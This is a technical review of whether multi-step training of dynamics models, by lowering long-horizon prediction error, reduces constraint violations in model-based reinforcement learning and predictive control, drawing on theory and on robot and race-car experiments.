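# Does lower long-horizon prediction error reduce constraint violations in model-based reinforcement learning?

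## How prediction error could lead to a constraint violation

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as the controller of a robot or a car, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to receive more. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also learns a dynamics model, a function that predicts the next state of the environment from the current state and the chosen action. Researchers call this function a world model when it works on an internal summary of observations such as camera images. In both cases, the agent can test actions in the model before taking them in the real environment, which is attractive for safety because simulated collisions hurt nobody.

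The model is always somewhat wrong, and usually more wrong the further ahead it predicts. Many researchers therefore train models on predictions several steps long instead of one step at a time, which often makes long forecasts more accurate. An agent with better long forecasts may still collide and fall just as often, because there are several stages between a forecast and a collision, and any of them can fail.

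### Rollouts and compounding error

A dynamics model $f_\theta$, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, takes the state $s_t$ and the action $a_t$ and returns a predicted next state. To see further ahead, the agent feeds the prediction back in as though it were the true state:

$$\hat s_{t+j}=f_\theta(\hat s_{t+j-1},\,a_{t+j-1}),\qquad \hat s_t=s_t .$$

The resulting trajectory is called a rollout. Every step after the first starts from a state that is already slightly wrong, so error tends to grow, which is called compounding error. *A Multi-step Loss Function for Robust Learning of the Dynamics* (Benechehab, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons for this growth. Errors pass from one call of the model to the next, and the model was trained only on true states but receives its own imperfect predictions in a rollout.

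Prediction error does not always grow explosively. In *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022) trained networks on small linear systems whose stability they could control. The error soon levelled off in stable systems and grew quickly near instability. The system affected error growth more than the kind of model or the details of training did. Like most studies in this literature, theirs measured error by running a known sequence of actions through the model and comparing the predicted states with the observed ones. Long-horizon error is the difference between those states many steps ahead.

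### Fitting the model to one step or to many

One-step training fits the model only to the next state, starting each time from the true current one. With $N$ recorded transitions, the usual squared-error loss is

$$L_1(\theta)=\frac1N\sum_t\big\lVert f_\theta(s_t,a_t)-s_{t+1}\big\rVert^2 .$$

Multi-step training rolls the model out for $h$ steps along the recorded actions and charges it for the error at each of them:

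$$L_h(\theta)=\frac1N\sum_t\sum_{j=1}^{h}\alpha_j\,\big\lVert \hat s_{t+j}-s_{t+j}\big\rVert^2,\qquad \sum_{j=1}^{h}\alpha_j=1 .$$

$h$ is the training horizon, and $h=1$ gives the one-step loss. Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021) weight all steps equally in *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents*, while Benechehab and colleagues let the weights $\alpha_j$ vary.

The two losses look alike, but their gradients, which tell the training procedure how to change $\theta$, differ in an important way. In the one-step loss $\theta$ affects each prediction once. In the multi-step loss it affects the prediction directly and also through every earlier prediction:

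$$\frac{d\hat s_{t+j}}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial f_\theta}{\partial\theta}+\frac{\partial f_\theta}{\partial s}\,\frac{d\hat s_{t+j-1}}{d\theta}.$$

For one-step training, the last term is zero because the input is a recorded state that does not depend on $\theta$. In the linear model $\hat s_{t+1}=\theta s_t$, the one-step prediction is $\theta s_t$ and its derivative with respect to $\theta$ is $s_t$. The two-step prediction is $\theta^2 s_t$ and its derivative is $2\theta s_t$, with each use of $\theta$ contributing $\theta s_t$. The fifty-step derivative is $50\,\theta^{49}s_t$, which is about 0.3 times the starting state for $\theta=0.9$ and more than 5,000 times the starting state for $\theta=1.1$. Ribeiro, Tiels and colleagues (2019), in *On the smoothness of nonlinear system identification*, prove more generally that the slope and curvature of the loss can grow exponentially with the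 length of the simulation unless the model draws neighbouring trajectories together. One-step training is therefore usually the easier optimization problem.

Are the long gradients worth this trouble? List, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiability in Unrolled Training of Neural Physics Simulators on Transient Dynamics*, compared one-step training with two multi-step variants on simulations of fluids and similar systems. One variant used the full gradient. The other rolled the model out but cut the gradient between steps, which removes the last term above. The full gradient did best and the cut one came close, so a good part of the benefit probably comes from letting the model train on its own imperfect states. (A different design, from Asadi, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model*, does away with the rollout and outputs the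 result of a whole action sequence directly.)

In a random environment, a false model can also have a lower multi-step prediction loss than the true one. Jiang (2024) constructs an example in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, using a loss that compares predicted and recorded rewards along recorded actions. In the true environment, the agent enters one of two states with equal probability, and an action that gives a reward of 1 in one state gives 0 in the other. The false model always predicts a third state in which every action gives a reward of 1/2. Its expected loss is 1/4, while the true model's is 1/2 because its random draw often disagrees with the recorded one. If the example involved a hazard instead of a reward, a model of this kind would predict the average of a safe outcome and a dangerous one.

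### Planning with a reward and a safety cost

A constraint violation is an entry into a forbidden state, such as a collision or a fall, in the real environment or in the simulator that stands for it. To keep violations apart from the task, safe reinforcement learning adds a safety cost $c(s,a)$ alongside the reward $r(s,a)$, for example 1 in a forbidden state and 0 elsewhere. The total over an episode is the safety cost of that episode. Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use the standard formulation, in which the agent looks for a policy $\pi$ (a rule for choosing actions) that solves

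$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb E\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le C .$$

Here $\gamma$ is slightly below 1 and discounts the far future, and $C$ is the permitted cost. The agent does not know the true dynamics, so it computes a predicted cost $\hat J_c(\pi)$ from rollouts of its model and compares this with $C$ instead.

Many agents do this through model predictive control (MPC), in which the agent uses the model to plan several steps ahead, executes the first action, observes the new state and plans again. The planner horizon is the number of steps the planner simulates to evaluate actions, and it can differ from the training horizon. A typical planner samples many action sequences, rolls each one out, scores them and samples new ones near the best. Replanning limits how far errors accumulate because each new rollout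 starts from a new observation, but it can't undo the effects of acting too late.

Ma and colleagues bound the damage that model error can do to the cost estimate. The true cost exceeds the predicted cost by at most

$$J_c(\pi)-\hat J_c(\pi)\;\le\;\frac{\gamma\beta}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb E\big[d(\hat T,T)\big],$$

where $d(\hat T,T)$ is a distance between the learned and true transitions, $\beta$ a constant that reflects the scale of the costs, and the average runs over the states and actions that the policy visits inside the model. This is the best theoretical support for the idea that accuracy buys safety. It is also weaker than it looks. It is an upper limit, so a model with a larger error may underestimate the cost less, or not at all. And if the predicted cost sits exactly at $C$, any underestimate, however small, takes the real cost over the limit.

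### The chain from forecast to violation

The hypothesis that better long forecasts make an agent safer has four links:

1. The model's forecasts many steps ahead come closer to what really happens.
2. The safety cost computed from those forecasts comes closer to the cost that each plan would really incur.
3. The planner, working from the better cost estimates, picks safer actions.
4. The agent, executing those actions, enters forbidden states less often.

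*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, traces a similar path in more detail. The path runs from a disturbed internal state to the prediction, the estimated cost, the ranking of plans, the action and finally the harm. The survey singles out errors that change a safety-relevant decision, such as which plan counts as feasible or which ranks as safest. An error of any size does no harm at that moment if it changes none of these decisions.

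The size of a prediction error can be a poor guide to whether a constraint will be violated. Suppose a car is approaching a wall at 10 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s², so it needs $10^2/(2\times5)=10$ m to stop. Its planner brakes at the last moment that its model predicts is safe. If the model uses a deceleration of 5.5 m/s², it predicts a stopping distance of 9.1 m. The car then starts braking 9.1 m from the wall and hits it at about 3 m/s.

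At ten model steps per second, the one-step error in this example is only 0.05 m/s in speed and 2.5 millimetres in position. Over the two seconds of braking, the position error grows to 0.9 m. Replanning does not prevent the collision, because the car is in an irrecoverable state once it is less than 10 m from the wall at full speed. An irrecoverable state is not yet a violation, but every action sequence from it leads to one. The car enters this state less than a tenth of a second before the planner, using the model, would start to brake.

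If the model instead assumes 4.58 m/s², it predicts a stopping distance of 10.9 m. The error is again 0.9 m, but in the other direction, so the car stops short of the wall. The car also stops short with a third model that overestimates the distance by 2 m. Changing that third model so that it underestimates the distance by 0.9 m would cut its error by more than half but cause a crash.

Squared error scores the first two models equally because it discards the sign of the error. A collision cost can depend on that sign, since it jumps from 0 to 1 at the wall and is constant on either side. Jiang shows that a small squared error guarantees an accurate estimate of the return when value changes smoothly with the state, but a cost with a jump gives no such guarantee near the jump. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes the same asymmetry in learned safety filters, which are controllers that step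 in when a state looks dangerous. According to the paper, prediction error makes the filter either too conservative or, more dangerously, overconfident in unsafe regions.

Even in this example, lower prediction error can help. If the model underestimates the stopping distance by only 0.1 m, the car hits the wall at 1 m/s instead of 3 m/s, which is still one violation but a less severe one. If the planner also keeps a margin of half a metre, the car stops before the wall. Planning against a stricter limit than the real one is called constraint tightening, and a fixed margin prevents the violation as long as the underestimate is smaller than the margin. Lower error then reduces violations, provided the reduction is in the dangerous errors, which here are underestimates of the stopping distance.

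### What can break each link

A model's average prediction error can fall a great deal without its predictions about the constraint improving, because the improvement may be in parts of the state that don't affect the constraint. *Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) compared relevant and irrelevant errors in a small grid world where an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Six of the twelve numbers that describe the state matter to the task, and the other six, such as the position of a wandering object, do not. Two models used the true dynamics with added noise, and their total multi-step errors were within 1% of each other. The agent reached the goal in 97% of episodes when the noise was on the irrelevant numbers, but in 37% when most of it was on the relevant ones. Across 55 models, success was only weakly related to total error (a rank correlation of −0.25)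 but closely related to error on the relevant numbers (−0.84).

Success in that experiment meant reaching the goal, so the results are evidence about planning in general and do not count violations. A second task was closer to a test of safety, because a colour bit that had been irrelevant now determined which of two cells was the goal and which was a terminal hazard. The ranking of the models reversed, although their total errors had not changed. Wang, Fan and Huang also found that learned models with similar average error could be systematically wrong about rare, decisive events. Violations are often events of this kind, so errors in predicting them barely change the average.

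If a planner ignores the constraint, predicted cost doesn't affect its actions. For example, if a car earns reward for speed and gets no penalty for hitting the wall, a perfect model will help it drive faster but give it no reason to avoid the wall. Wang, Zhang and colleagues rightly distinguish a hazard that is missing from the objective from one whose cost the model underestimates, because better prediction can fix only the underestimate. The formulation above has a milder version of this problem. The limit $C$ applies to expected cost, so a planner can satisfy it even if a few episodes have very high costs.

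Prediction error could also lead to a violation through model exploitation, the planner's tendency to choose actions whose predicted outcome is good only because the model is wrong. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (Bhamidipaty et al., 2026) formally defines a model as exploitable if one policy does better than another in the model but worse in reality. The paper proves that this is essentially unavoidable for large sets of policies, but derives a safe planning horizon for a looser definition that tolerates small losses.

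Tian, Wen and Li (2026) measured this effect in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*. In one of their tasks, an agent has to pass through a door between two rooms to reach a goal. The planner draws 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, and draws new ones around those. Cost here means distance from the goal as the world model represents it, not a safety cost. After 11 rounds, the plans succeeded on 56% of problems. After 30 rounds, they succeeded on only 39%, even though the predicted cost kept falling. On all 61 problems that allowed the comparison, the plan that failed had a lower predicted cost than the earlier plan that had worked. The effect was small in six of the thirteen combinations of model, task and planner, where the final plan failed on at most 8% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved.

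A planner would also select for errors in predicted safety cost, since plans whose collisions the model fails to predict have the lowest predicted cost. Lower average error does not rule this out, because a long search needs to find only a few plans whose cost the model underestimates. A common defence is to train several models on the same task, called an ensemble, and use their disagreement to estimate uncertainty.

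States outside the data are the last weak point. Long-horizon error describes recorded action sequences, and a planner is free to leave them. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) describes how optimized actions push a world model into regions that training rarely or never covered, where its errors are large and then accumulate. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, reproduce a bound that keeps the two sources of trouble apart. For a policy $\pi$, the difference between the predicted and the real return is at most

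$$\frac{\sqrt2\,\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big(\sqrt{\epsilon_{\text{model}}}+2\sqrt{\epsilon_\pi}\Big),$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, $\epsilon_{\text{model}}$ the model's one-step error on the data, and $\epsilon_\pi$ a measure of how far the policy departs from the one that collected the data. Putting a bounded safety cost in place of the reward gives the same form. A better fit to the recorded data shrinks only $\epsilon_{\text{model}}$. Restricting the planner to familiar actions helps only in part. When Tian and colleagues clipped every action to the range of the training data, the share of solved problems that the planner went on to lose fell from 52% to 37% on the task with the door. On a task with a robot arm and a cube it stayed at 16%, because familiar actions can still add up to an unfamiliar sequence.

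### Two questions that experiments often merge

Whether multi-step training lowers long-horizon error is one question. Whether lower long-horizon error lowers violations is another, and the two call for different measurements.

Open-loop evaluation measures prediction error by comparing a model's predictions with recorded data, without letting the agent act. In *Fast LeWorldModel* (2026), for example, each model receives the same first observation and the same future actions, and the experimenters compare its predictions with what followed over 50 steps. Closed-loop evaluation lets the agent act with the model and measures what happens, so only closed-loop evaluation can count violations. The two results can differ. In *DDP-WM* (2026), removing one module from a world model barely changed its open-loop error, but the module was key to successful closed-loop planning. Lambert, Amos and colleagues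 had already named the general problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), and Lutter and colleagues found that error and reward diverged as the training horizon grew.

Even a closed-loop experiment may leave violations unmeasured, because reward is not the same as safety cost. When an experiment does count violations, comparing a one-step model with a multi-step model can still mislead, because changing the loss may alter the location and direction of the errors as well as their average size. If the agent with the multi-step model crashes less, the cause could be smaller error, or it could be that the model now overestimates stopping distances. To distinguish these explanations, an experiment needs to hold the data, planner and constraint fixed and report signed error near the constraint. Preferably, it would also vary the error directly, as Wang, Fan and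 Huang did by adding noise.

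## Linear predictive control: from error bounds to safety margins

The hypothesis has its clearest theoretical support in control engineering. Engineers there often work with linear systems, which evolve as

$$s_{t+1}=As_t+Ba_t+w_t .$$

The matrices $A$ and $B$ determine how the current state and action affect the next state, and $w_t$ is a disturbance such as a gust of wind. For these systems, engineers can sometimes prove a bound on the forecast error and use it to set a safety margin that keeps MPC away from forbidden states. A more accurate model allows a smaller margin, but the controller may then operate closer to the forbidden states, so it doesn't necessarily violate fewer constraints.

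### Turning an error bound into a margin

Suppose the temperature $z$ of a reactor must not exceed 100 degrees, and the forecast $k$ steps ahead is never wrong by more than $\tau_k$:

$$|z_{t+k}-\hat z_{t+k}|\le\tau_k .$$

Under constraint tightening, the planner keeps the forecast at or below $100-\tau_k$, so the real temperature is at most $\hat z_{t+k}+\tau_k\le 100$. If the ten-step forecast can be wrong by up to 4 degrees, the planner keeps that forecast at or below 96. The direction of the error matters less here than it did for the braking car, because the margin covers the worst case.

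This proof is valid only if the bound holds for every state and action sequence the planner may use. An unnecessarily large bound is still safe, but it may rule out useful plans, or all plans.

Gaussian disturbances are unbounded, so no finite margin covers them completely. Engineers instead impose a chance constraint, which requires the state to stay within the limit with a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the forecast error is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma_k$, a margin of $1.64\,\sigma_k$ meets the 95% requirement.

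### Rolling the model forward or jumping ahead

How large the margin has to be depends partly on the form of the model. Köhler, Wabersich and colleagues (2022), in *State space models vs. multi-step predictors in predictive control*, compared two forms. A state-space model consists of estimates of $A$ and $B$, which the planner rolls out one step at a time. A direct predictor jumps $k$ steps in one calculation, with separate matrices for each $k$:

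$$\hat s_{t+k}=G_k\,s_t+H_k\,(a_t,\dots,a_{t+k-1}).$$

If the engineer knows the true dynamics, $G_k=A^k$ and $H_k=[A^{k-1}B,\dots,B]$, and both forms lead to the same optimal actions. They differ when the engineer has to estimate the matrices from data.

Suppose a state-space model has a scalar state, $s_{t+1}=\theta s_t$, and the estimate of $\theta$ is 0.9 but may be wrong by up to 0.05. Starting from $s=1$, the ten-step forecast is $0.9^{10}\approx0.35$, but the true value could be anywhere between $0.85^{10}\approx0.20$ and $0.95^{10}\approx0.60$. When $\theta$ is a matrix, the forecast contains products of many uncertain entries, and finding the exact worst case is generally intractable.

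The usual remedy is a tube, a sequence of sets, one for each step, that each contain every state the system could be in at that step. To build one, the engineer works out which states are possible after one step, encloses them in a simple shape such as a box, and repeats the calculation from that shape. Each shape includes some states that the system cannot reach, and the excess accumulates with each step.

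The excess can be very large even when the model is exact and the system is stable. For example, a system might rotate its two-dimensional state by 45° and shrink it by 10% at each step, with an initial uncertainty of one unit in each direction, which forms a square. After ten steps the square has turned through 450°, so it is upright again, and it extends about 0.35 units in each direction. Enclosing the tilted square in an upright box at every step instead multiplies its size by $0.9\sqrt2\approx1.27$ per step, which gives about 11 units after ten steps, so the margin is 32 times too large.

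A direct predictor needs no such chain of enclosures. Its unknown entries multiply the current state and the planned actions, both of which the planner knows, so the error is linear in the unknowns. For a limit of the form $h^\top s\le1$ and a known current state, Köhler and colleagues derive the condition

$$h^\top\hat s_{t+k}+r_k\left\lVert\Sigma_k^{1/2}\left(\begin{bmatrix}s_t\\a_{t:t+k-1}\end{bmatrix}\otimes h\right)\right\rVert+c\,\bar\sigma_k\le1 .$$

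$\Sigma_k$ is the covariance of the estimated parameters, $r_k$ depends on the required confidence, and $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of the state and action vector by $h$. The middle term is the margin for parameter uncertainty, which grows with the size of the planned actions. The last term is the margin for disturbances. If the whole constraint must hold with 95% probability and the parameter bound holds with 99%, this margin must cover the disturbances with probability $0.95/0.99$, or about 96%.

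The direct predictor needs extra parameters for this simplicity. With three state variables and one action, a one-step model has 12 parameters and a ten-step direct predictor has 39. At 99% confidence, the extra parameters raise $r_k$ from 5.1 to 7.9. Estimation is also harder, because consecutive ten-step records share nine of their ten disturbances. Ignoring the resulting correlation can bias the estimate, and correcting for it requires knowing the dynamics that the engineer is trying to estimate.

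For a single plan, then, the direct predictor often gives the tighter margin. Köhler and colleagues are more cautious about repeated planning, because separately estimated predictors can contradict each other. Applying a five-step predictor twice need not give the same forecast as the ten-step predictor. They gave no numerical comparison and listed one as an open issue. (Balim, Carron and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Data-Driven Predictive Control*, later built a chance-constrained controller on direct predictors for systems with noisy measurements.)

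### How much smaller the margins become

Terzi, Farina and colleagues (2021) describe a controller in *Robust multi-rate predictive control using multi-step prediction models learned from data*. They assume that every disturbance has a maximum size. For each number of steps $p$, they find all the linear predictors compatible with the recorded data, then choose the one whose worst-case error against that whole set is smallest. They prove that its error bound is never larger than the bound for a one-step model rolled out $p$ times. The main reason is that a rolled-out linear model is itself a linear $p$-step predictor, so it was either already among the candidates or incompatible with the data.

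Terzi and colleagues tested the controller on a simulated third-order system whose output and input both had to stay between −10 and 10. They identified predictors for one to ten steps ahead from 1,000 data points. An earlier controller from the same group, which based its margins on a rolled-out model, had tightened the output limit to 7.7 at every step. The new limits ranged from 7.4 to 9.3 and were looser at nine of the ten steps. The average margin fell from 2.3 to 1.4.

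Only part of this reduction comes from better prediction. The new controller replans every ten steps and applies all ten actions in between, which avoids contradictions between predictors. This also changes the feedback that corrects deviations from the plan, and that feedback affects the margin too. The controller also can't react to a new observation until the ten steps are over.

*Homothetic tube model predictive control with multi-step predictors* (Saccani, Ferrari-Trecate and colleagues, 2023) used the same system to compare its method with state-space methods and the controller of Terzi and colleagues. Each planner had to push the output as low as possible while guaranteeing that it stayed above −1. Over 50 steps, the paper's direct predictor, combined with a tube that can change size, gave a much narrower tube than the others. One state-space tube grew without limit when the planner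 used a simple shape. A more complex shape would have reduced the problem, but it would have required up to a thousand times as many variables and constraints.

Saccani and colleagues present the narrower tube as an advantage because it lets the system operate closer to its constraints. They compared single plans and did not count violations, since every method was designed to rule them out.

### When the direct predictor is actually more accurate

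A smaller error bound does not guarantee a smaller error. In *Learning with Imperfect Models*, Somalwar, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied the average squared error of linear predictors as the amount of data grows. They proved that rolling out a one-step model gives lower error if the model class is correct, meaning that the model can represent the true dynamics and the full state is observed. A direct predictor can have lower error if the state is only partly observed but is modeled as if it were fully observed.

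*Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control* (Somalwar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) extends the same group's analysis to a one-step model with multi-step training, the method that most of the reinforcement learning experiments use. When the model class is correct, one-step training does best, followed by multi-step training and then the direct predictor. With partial observation, this order reverses once there is enough data.

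For the system $s_{t+1}=\theta s_t+w_t$ with $N$ data points, their formulas give an avoidable two-step error proportional to $4\theta^2/N$ for the rolled-out one-step model and $(1+3\theta^2)/N$ for the direct predictor. The direct predictor's error is 75% larger at $\theta=0.5$ but only 6% larger at $\theta=0.9$. The one-step model has lower error because it uses the fact that the same $\theta$ applies at every step and its training targets contain one step's noise instead of two.

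Sensor noise can reverse the result. Let $\theta=0.9$, and suppose that half the variance of each measurement is noise. A one-step fit to the measurements then converges to 0.45 instead of 0.9, because the noise halves the best coefficient. Rolling this model out for two steps gives $0.45^2\approx0.20$, which applies the correction for noise twice. The best two-step coefficient is $0.5\times0.9^2\approx0.41$, and a direct predictor converges to it. More data does not help the one-step model, since its two-step forecast converges to the wrong value. A model that used a longer history of measurements could correct much of this error with the same training horizon, but Somalwar and colleagues restrict all their predictors to the latest measurement.

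This is compatible with the theorem of Terzi and colleagues, in which direct predictors never have the larger bound, because the two results concern different errors. Terzi and colleagues judge both forms against every $p$-step predictor that fits the data, including predictors that no single one-step model could produce. Somalwar and colleagues measure the average error against the true system. The direct predictor can therefore have a larger average error even when its error bound is smaller.

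Somalwar and colleagues also tested the predictors in closed loop, using MPC with a planner horizon of 20 and a quadratic cost on observations and actions. With full-state observations, one-step training gave a lower control cost than multi-step training, as their theory suggests for long horizons. The direct predictor also gave a lower control cost than multi-step training, even though its prediction error was higher. So even in a small linear system, the model with lower prediction error does not always produce the better controller.

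In one partially observed system, only the direct predictor produced a stable controller. Both one-step models produced controllers under which the state grew without limit. The experiment had no constraints, but such growth would eventually violate any fixed constraint on the state, so this is the best evidence here that multi-step prediction could prevent violations. Somalwar and colleagues offer two explanations, that the direct predictor has lower error and that its loss puts more weight on the directions of motion that matter for stability. Under the second explanation, the benefit would come from the direction of the errors rather than their average size.

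### What lower error buys when the bound is valid

If the worst-case error bound is valid and the controller finds a feasible plan at every step, there are no constraint violations, whether the model is accurate or poor. A poor model needs a larger safety margin. Lower error therefore can't reduce violations, and its benefit is usually better performance.

The same is true of chance constraints if the planner goes as close to the limit as allowed. Suppose the limit is 10 and the forecast error has a standard deviation of 1. To stay within the limit with 95% probability, the planner keeps its forecast at or below 8.36. If a better model halves the standard deviation, the forecast can go up to 9.18. The output exceeds 10 with 5% probability in both cases. The better model reduces violations only if the engineer keeps the old margin, which lowers the probability to about 1 in 2,000.

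Lower error can also make a task feasible. If the forecast can be wrong by 3 units in either direction and the permitted range is 5 units wide, no forecast is provably safe. With an error bound of 1 unit, forecasts within the middle 3 units of the range are provably safe. A planner without a feasible plan has to relax a constraint or switch to a backup action, and either could lead to a violation. Lower error can therefore reduce violations, although this depends on the size of the bound and the quality of the backup.

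A planner can lose its feasible plan even when every error bound is valid. Suppose a five-minute forecast made at noon shows that a plan will be safe at 12:05. One minute later, the planner uses a separate four-minute predictor for the same moment. If that predictor has a looser bound, the planner may be unable to confirm that the plan is safe, even though it still is. Steffen and Cannon (2026), in *Robust Multi-step Model Predictive Control with Guaranteed Stability*, solve this by letting the planner reuse the earlier forecast, which is still valid. When they doubled the disturbance bounds for the third and fourth steps ahead in a simulation, the planner lost its feasible plan at the next two time steps. Reusing earlier forecasts restored it both times. They prove that if the error bounds hold, a controller that uses this method and starts with a feasible plan will always have one and will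 never violate its constraints.

### When the bound is wrong

If the real error exceeds the bound, the proof no longer applies, and a smaller margin leaves less room for the excess. At the eighth step, Terzi and colleagues' controller allows a planned output of 9.3, where the earlier controller allowed 7.7. If the real output were 1.5 above the plan, the new controller would exceed the limit of 10 and the earlier one would not.

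A more accurate model can therefore cause more violations if the engineer underestimates its error. If the engineer believes that the model with a standard deviation of 0.5 has one of 0.25, the margin shrinks to 0.41, and a planner that uses the full permitted range exceeds the limit about one time in five. With the less accurate model, which has a correctly estimated standard deviation of 1, the planner exceeds it one time in twenty.

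Valid bounds are hard to obtain even for linear systems. Terzi and colleagues cannot compute their exact bound because it requires the set of all measurements and actions that could occur together, so they take the worst case over the recorded data and inflate it by chosen factors. Saccani and colleagues warn that guarantees based on recorded data may fail if the controlled system behaves very differently from those data. This is a serious weakness in reinforcement learning because of model exploitation.

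Steffen and Cannon note that their proof requires a bound on every possible error, whereas tests on a finite sample give only an approximate bound with some level of confidence. If 1,000 independent test forecasts all fall within an estimated bound, we can conclude with 95% confidence that at most about 0.3% of forecasts from the same distribution fall outside it. For a robot that makes ten decisions a second, a 0.3% rate would put 108 forecasts an hour outside the bound. The planner may also change the distribution, so the 0.3% estimate may not hold.

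For neural networks the difficulty is greater. In the linear case the error is linear in the unknown parameters, so standard optimization methods can find the worst case over all parameters that fit the data. Neural networks have no such structure, and engineers usually have to fall back on a general bound. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard one. If the one-step error never exceeds $\epsilon$, and one step of the dynamics can multiply the distance between two states by at most $L>1$, the error after $H$ steps can grow roughly like

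$$\epsilon\,\frac{L^H}{L-1}.$$

With a one-step error of 1 millimetre, $L=1.2$ and 50 steps, the bound comes to about 45 metres. The real error would probably be far smaller, but a planner that had to respect the bound could not move a robot through a building. The calculation also assumes that the maximum one-step error is known, while a test set normally provides an average.

Multi-step training lowers the average prediction error but doesn't provide a bound on the maximum error. Steffen and Cannon mention that multi-step neural predictors can have a lower average error than a rolled-out one-step model, but they build the predictors in their own example from known equations. In reinforcement learning, researchers mostly replace the bound with an estimate, such as a penalty based on ensemble disagreement, and have to count constraint violations to check whether the resulting safety margin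 is large enough.

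## Legged robots, racing cars and learned safety filters

Nobody has proven an error bound for a legged robot making repeated contact with the ground or a car sliding through a corner, so researchers can only measure safety by counting falls, collisions and departures from the track. Their experiments give good evidence that multi-step training improves long forecasts and that better models improve control. However, few researchers counted violations, and those who did also changed things other than the training loss.

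### Multi-step training for walking robots

Yang, Caluwaerts and colleagues (2019), in *Data Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Legged Robots*, taught Minitaur, a small four-legged robot, to walk using 4.5 minutes of data. Its MPC planner predicted 75 steps, or 0.45 seconds, ahead. For each plan, the planner ran five rounds of 400 candidate action sequences, which required 150,000 predictions in less than 60 milliseconds.

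That speed requirement explains the choice of training loss. When a foot hits the ground, the predicted and real motions can separate quickly even if the one-step error is small. Other researchers had used ensembles to improve long forecasts, but an ensemble of five models would need up to five times as many predictions per plan. Yang and colleagues instead kept a single network and trained it on 20-step rollouts, which makes training slower but leaves planning time unchanged. Their network predicts the change in the state, and the loss is

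$$L(\theta)=\frac1N\sum_t\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big\lVert (s_{t+j}-s_{t+j-1})-f_\theta(\hat s_{t+j-1},a_{t+j-1})\big\rVert^2,\qquad n=20 .$$

This loss differs slightly from the multi-step loss $L_h$ given earlier. The network still receives its own predicted states, but the loss compares only the predicted and recorded changes. If the first prediction makes the robot 0.1 m/s too fast and every later change is correct, this loss counts the error once, while $L_h$ counts it at all 20 steps.

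Yang and colleagues tested the loss only in simulation. With one-step training, the model could not follow the robot's motion over a long horizon, and the controller did not reach a high reward. Forecasts of the robot's speed on a new trajectory also improved steadily as the training horizon grew. The network and planner stayed the same, so the comparison comes close to isolating the effect of the loss. However, the system alternates between training and collecting data, so a worse model probably also led to less useful data.

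The experiment did not count falls. A fall would lower the reward, but so would walking too slowly, and the reward depends almost entirely on speed. Leaning over by 30 degrees lowers the reward about as much as a speed error of 0.003 m/s.

Another test in the same study shows that reward can be a poor indicator of physical damage. The planner normally adjusts a built-in rhythmic leg motion. In simulation, the robot earned a similar reward with and without this rhythm. On the real robot without it, the motors overheated and the jerky movements damaged their mounts, so the researchers stopped the test early. The rhythm protected the robot by restricting its actions rather than through better prediction.

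Multi-step training has since worked on larger robots. In *Robotic World Model*, Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) trained a network on its own eight-step predictions and used it as a simulator in which a policy could practise for 100 steps at a time. The resulting policies controlled two physical robots, the four-legged ANYmal D and the humanoid Unitree G1. Walking requires a robot to avoid falling, so this success is also indirect evidence for safety.

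### More accurate simulators, fewer walking robots

In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) independently audited the ANYmal D model, evaluating prediction separately from walking. Singh retrained the network on ten recorded walks, holding out each one in turn. On all ten held-out walks, the model trained on rollouts had a lower error after 368 steps (7.4 seconds) than the model trained on one-step predictions. At two seconds, the one-step model's error was 2.6 times as large, although it was more accurate one step ahead. This is strong evidence that the rollout training loss itself improves long forecasts.

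Singh then trained policies inside 33 learned simulators, ran the policies in a separate physics simulation of the robot, and recorded how often it fell. Every policy from a simulator that Singh had trained from scratch made the robot fall or stand still, whatever the simulator's training loss. Lack of data may be the reason, since the public recording contains about 0.1% as many transitions as Li and colleagues used.

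A second test started from the model that Li and colleagues had released, which does produce walking policies. Singh fine-tuned 18 copies of it on data from the new physics simulation. All 18 predicted that simulation better than the original did, both one and eight steps ahead, yet 13 of them produced failing policies, some after as few as 20 fine-tuning steps. Lower error over a few steps can therefore accompany much worse control. However, the failing policies may not have violated any constraint, because a policy can fail by standing still. The comparison also stops at eight steps, while the policies train on rollouts of 100, so it is unclear whether the failing copies were also more accurate over 100 steps.

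Singh's inspection of the code and data suggests why better forecasts might not prevent falls. The robot never falls in the public recording, so a model can predict all of it accurately without learning anything about falling. A separate network predicts foot contacts and falls, and it trains only on true states. Multi-step training therefore improves the forecast of the robot's body and joints, but the network that predicts falls is never trained on the imperfect states it will receive in a rollout.

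The model's uncertainty estimate would also make a poor safety margin. Disagreement within the ensemble had a rank correlation of 0.90 with prediction error at 100 steps. But only 4.6% of real outcomes fell within one predicted standard deviation, compared with 68% for a well-calibrated estimate.

### Racing cars: faster laps, equally few violations

Racing rewards driving close to the constraint, so it should be a good test of whether prediction error causes violations. *Vehicle Prediction Model for Enhanced MPC Path Tracking in Formula Student Driverless* (Baader, Bergerhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds learned corrections to a simple physical model of a student-built race car. On a slippery simulated track, this cut the one-step error by 57% compared with a purely physical model, and the car followed its intended path more closely. One lap per model on the real car gave the same ranking.

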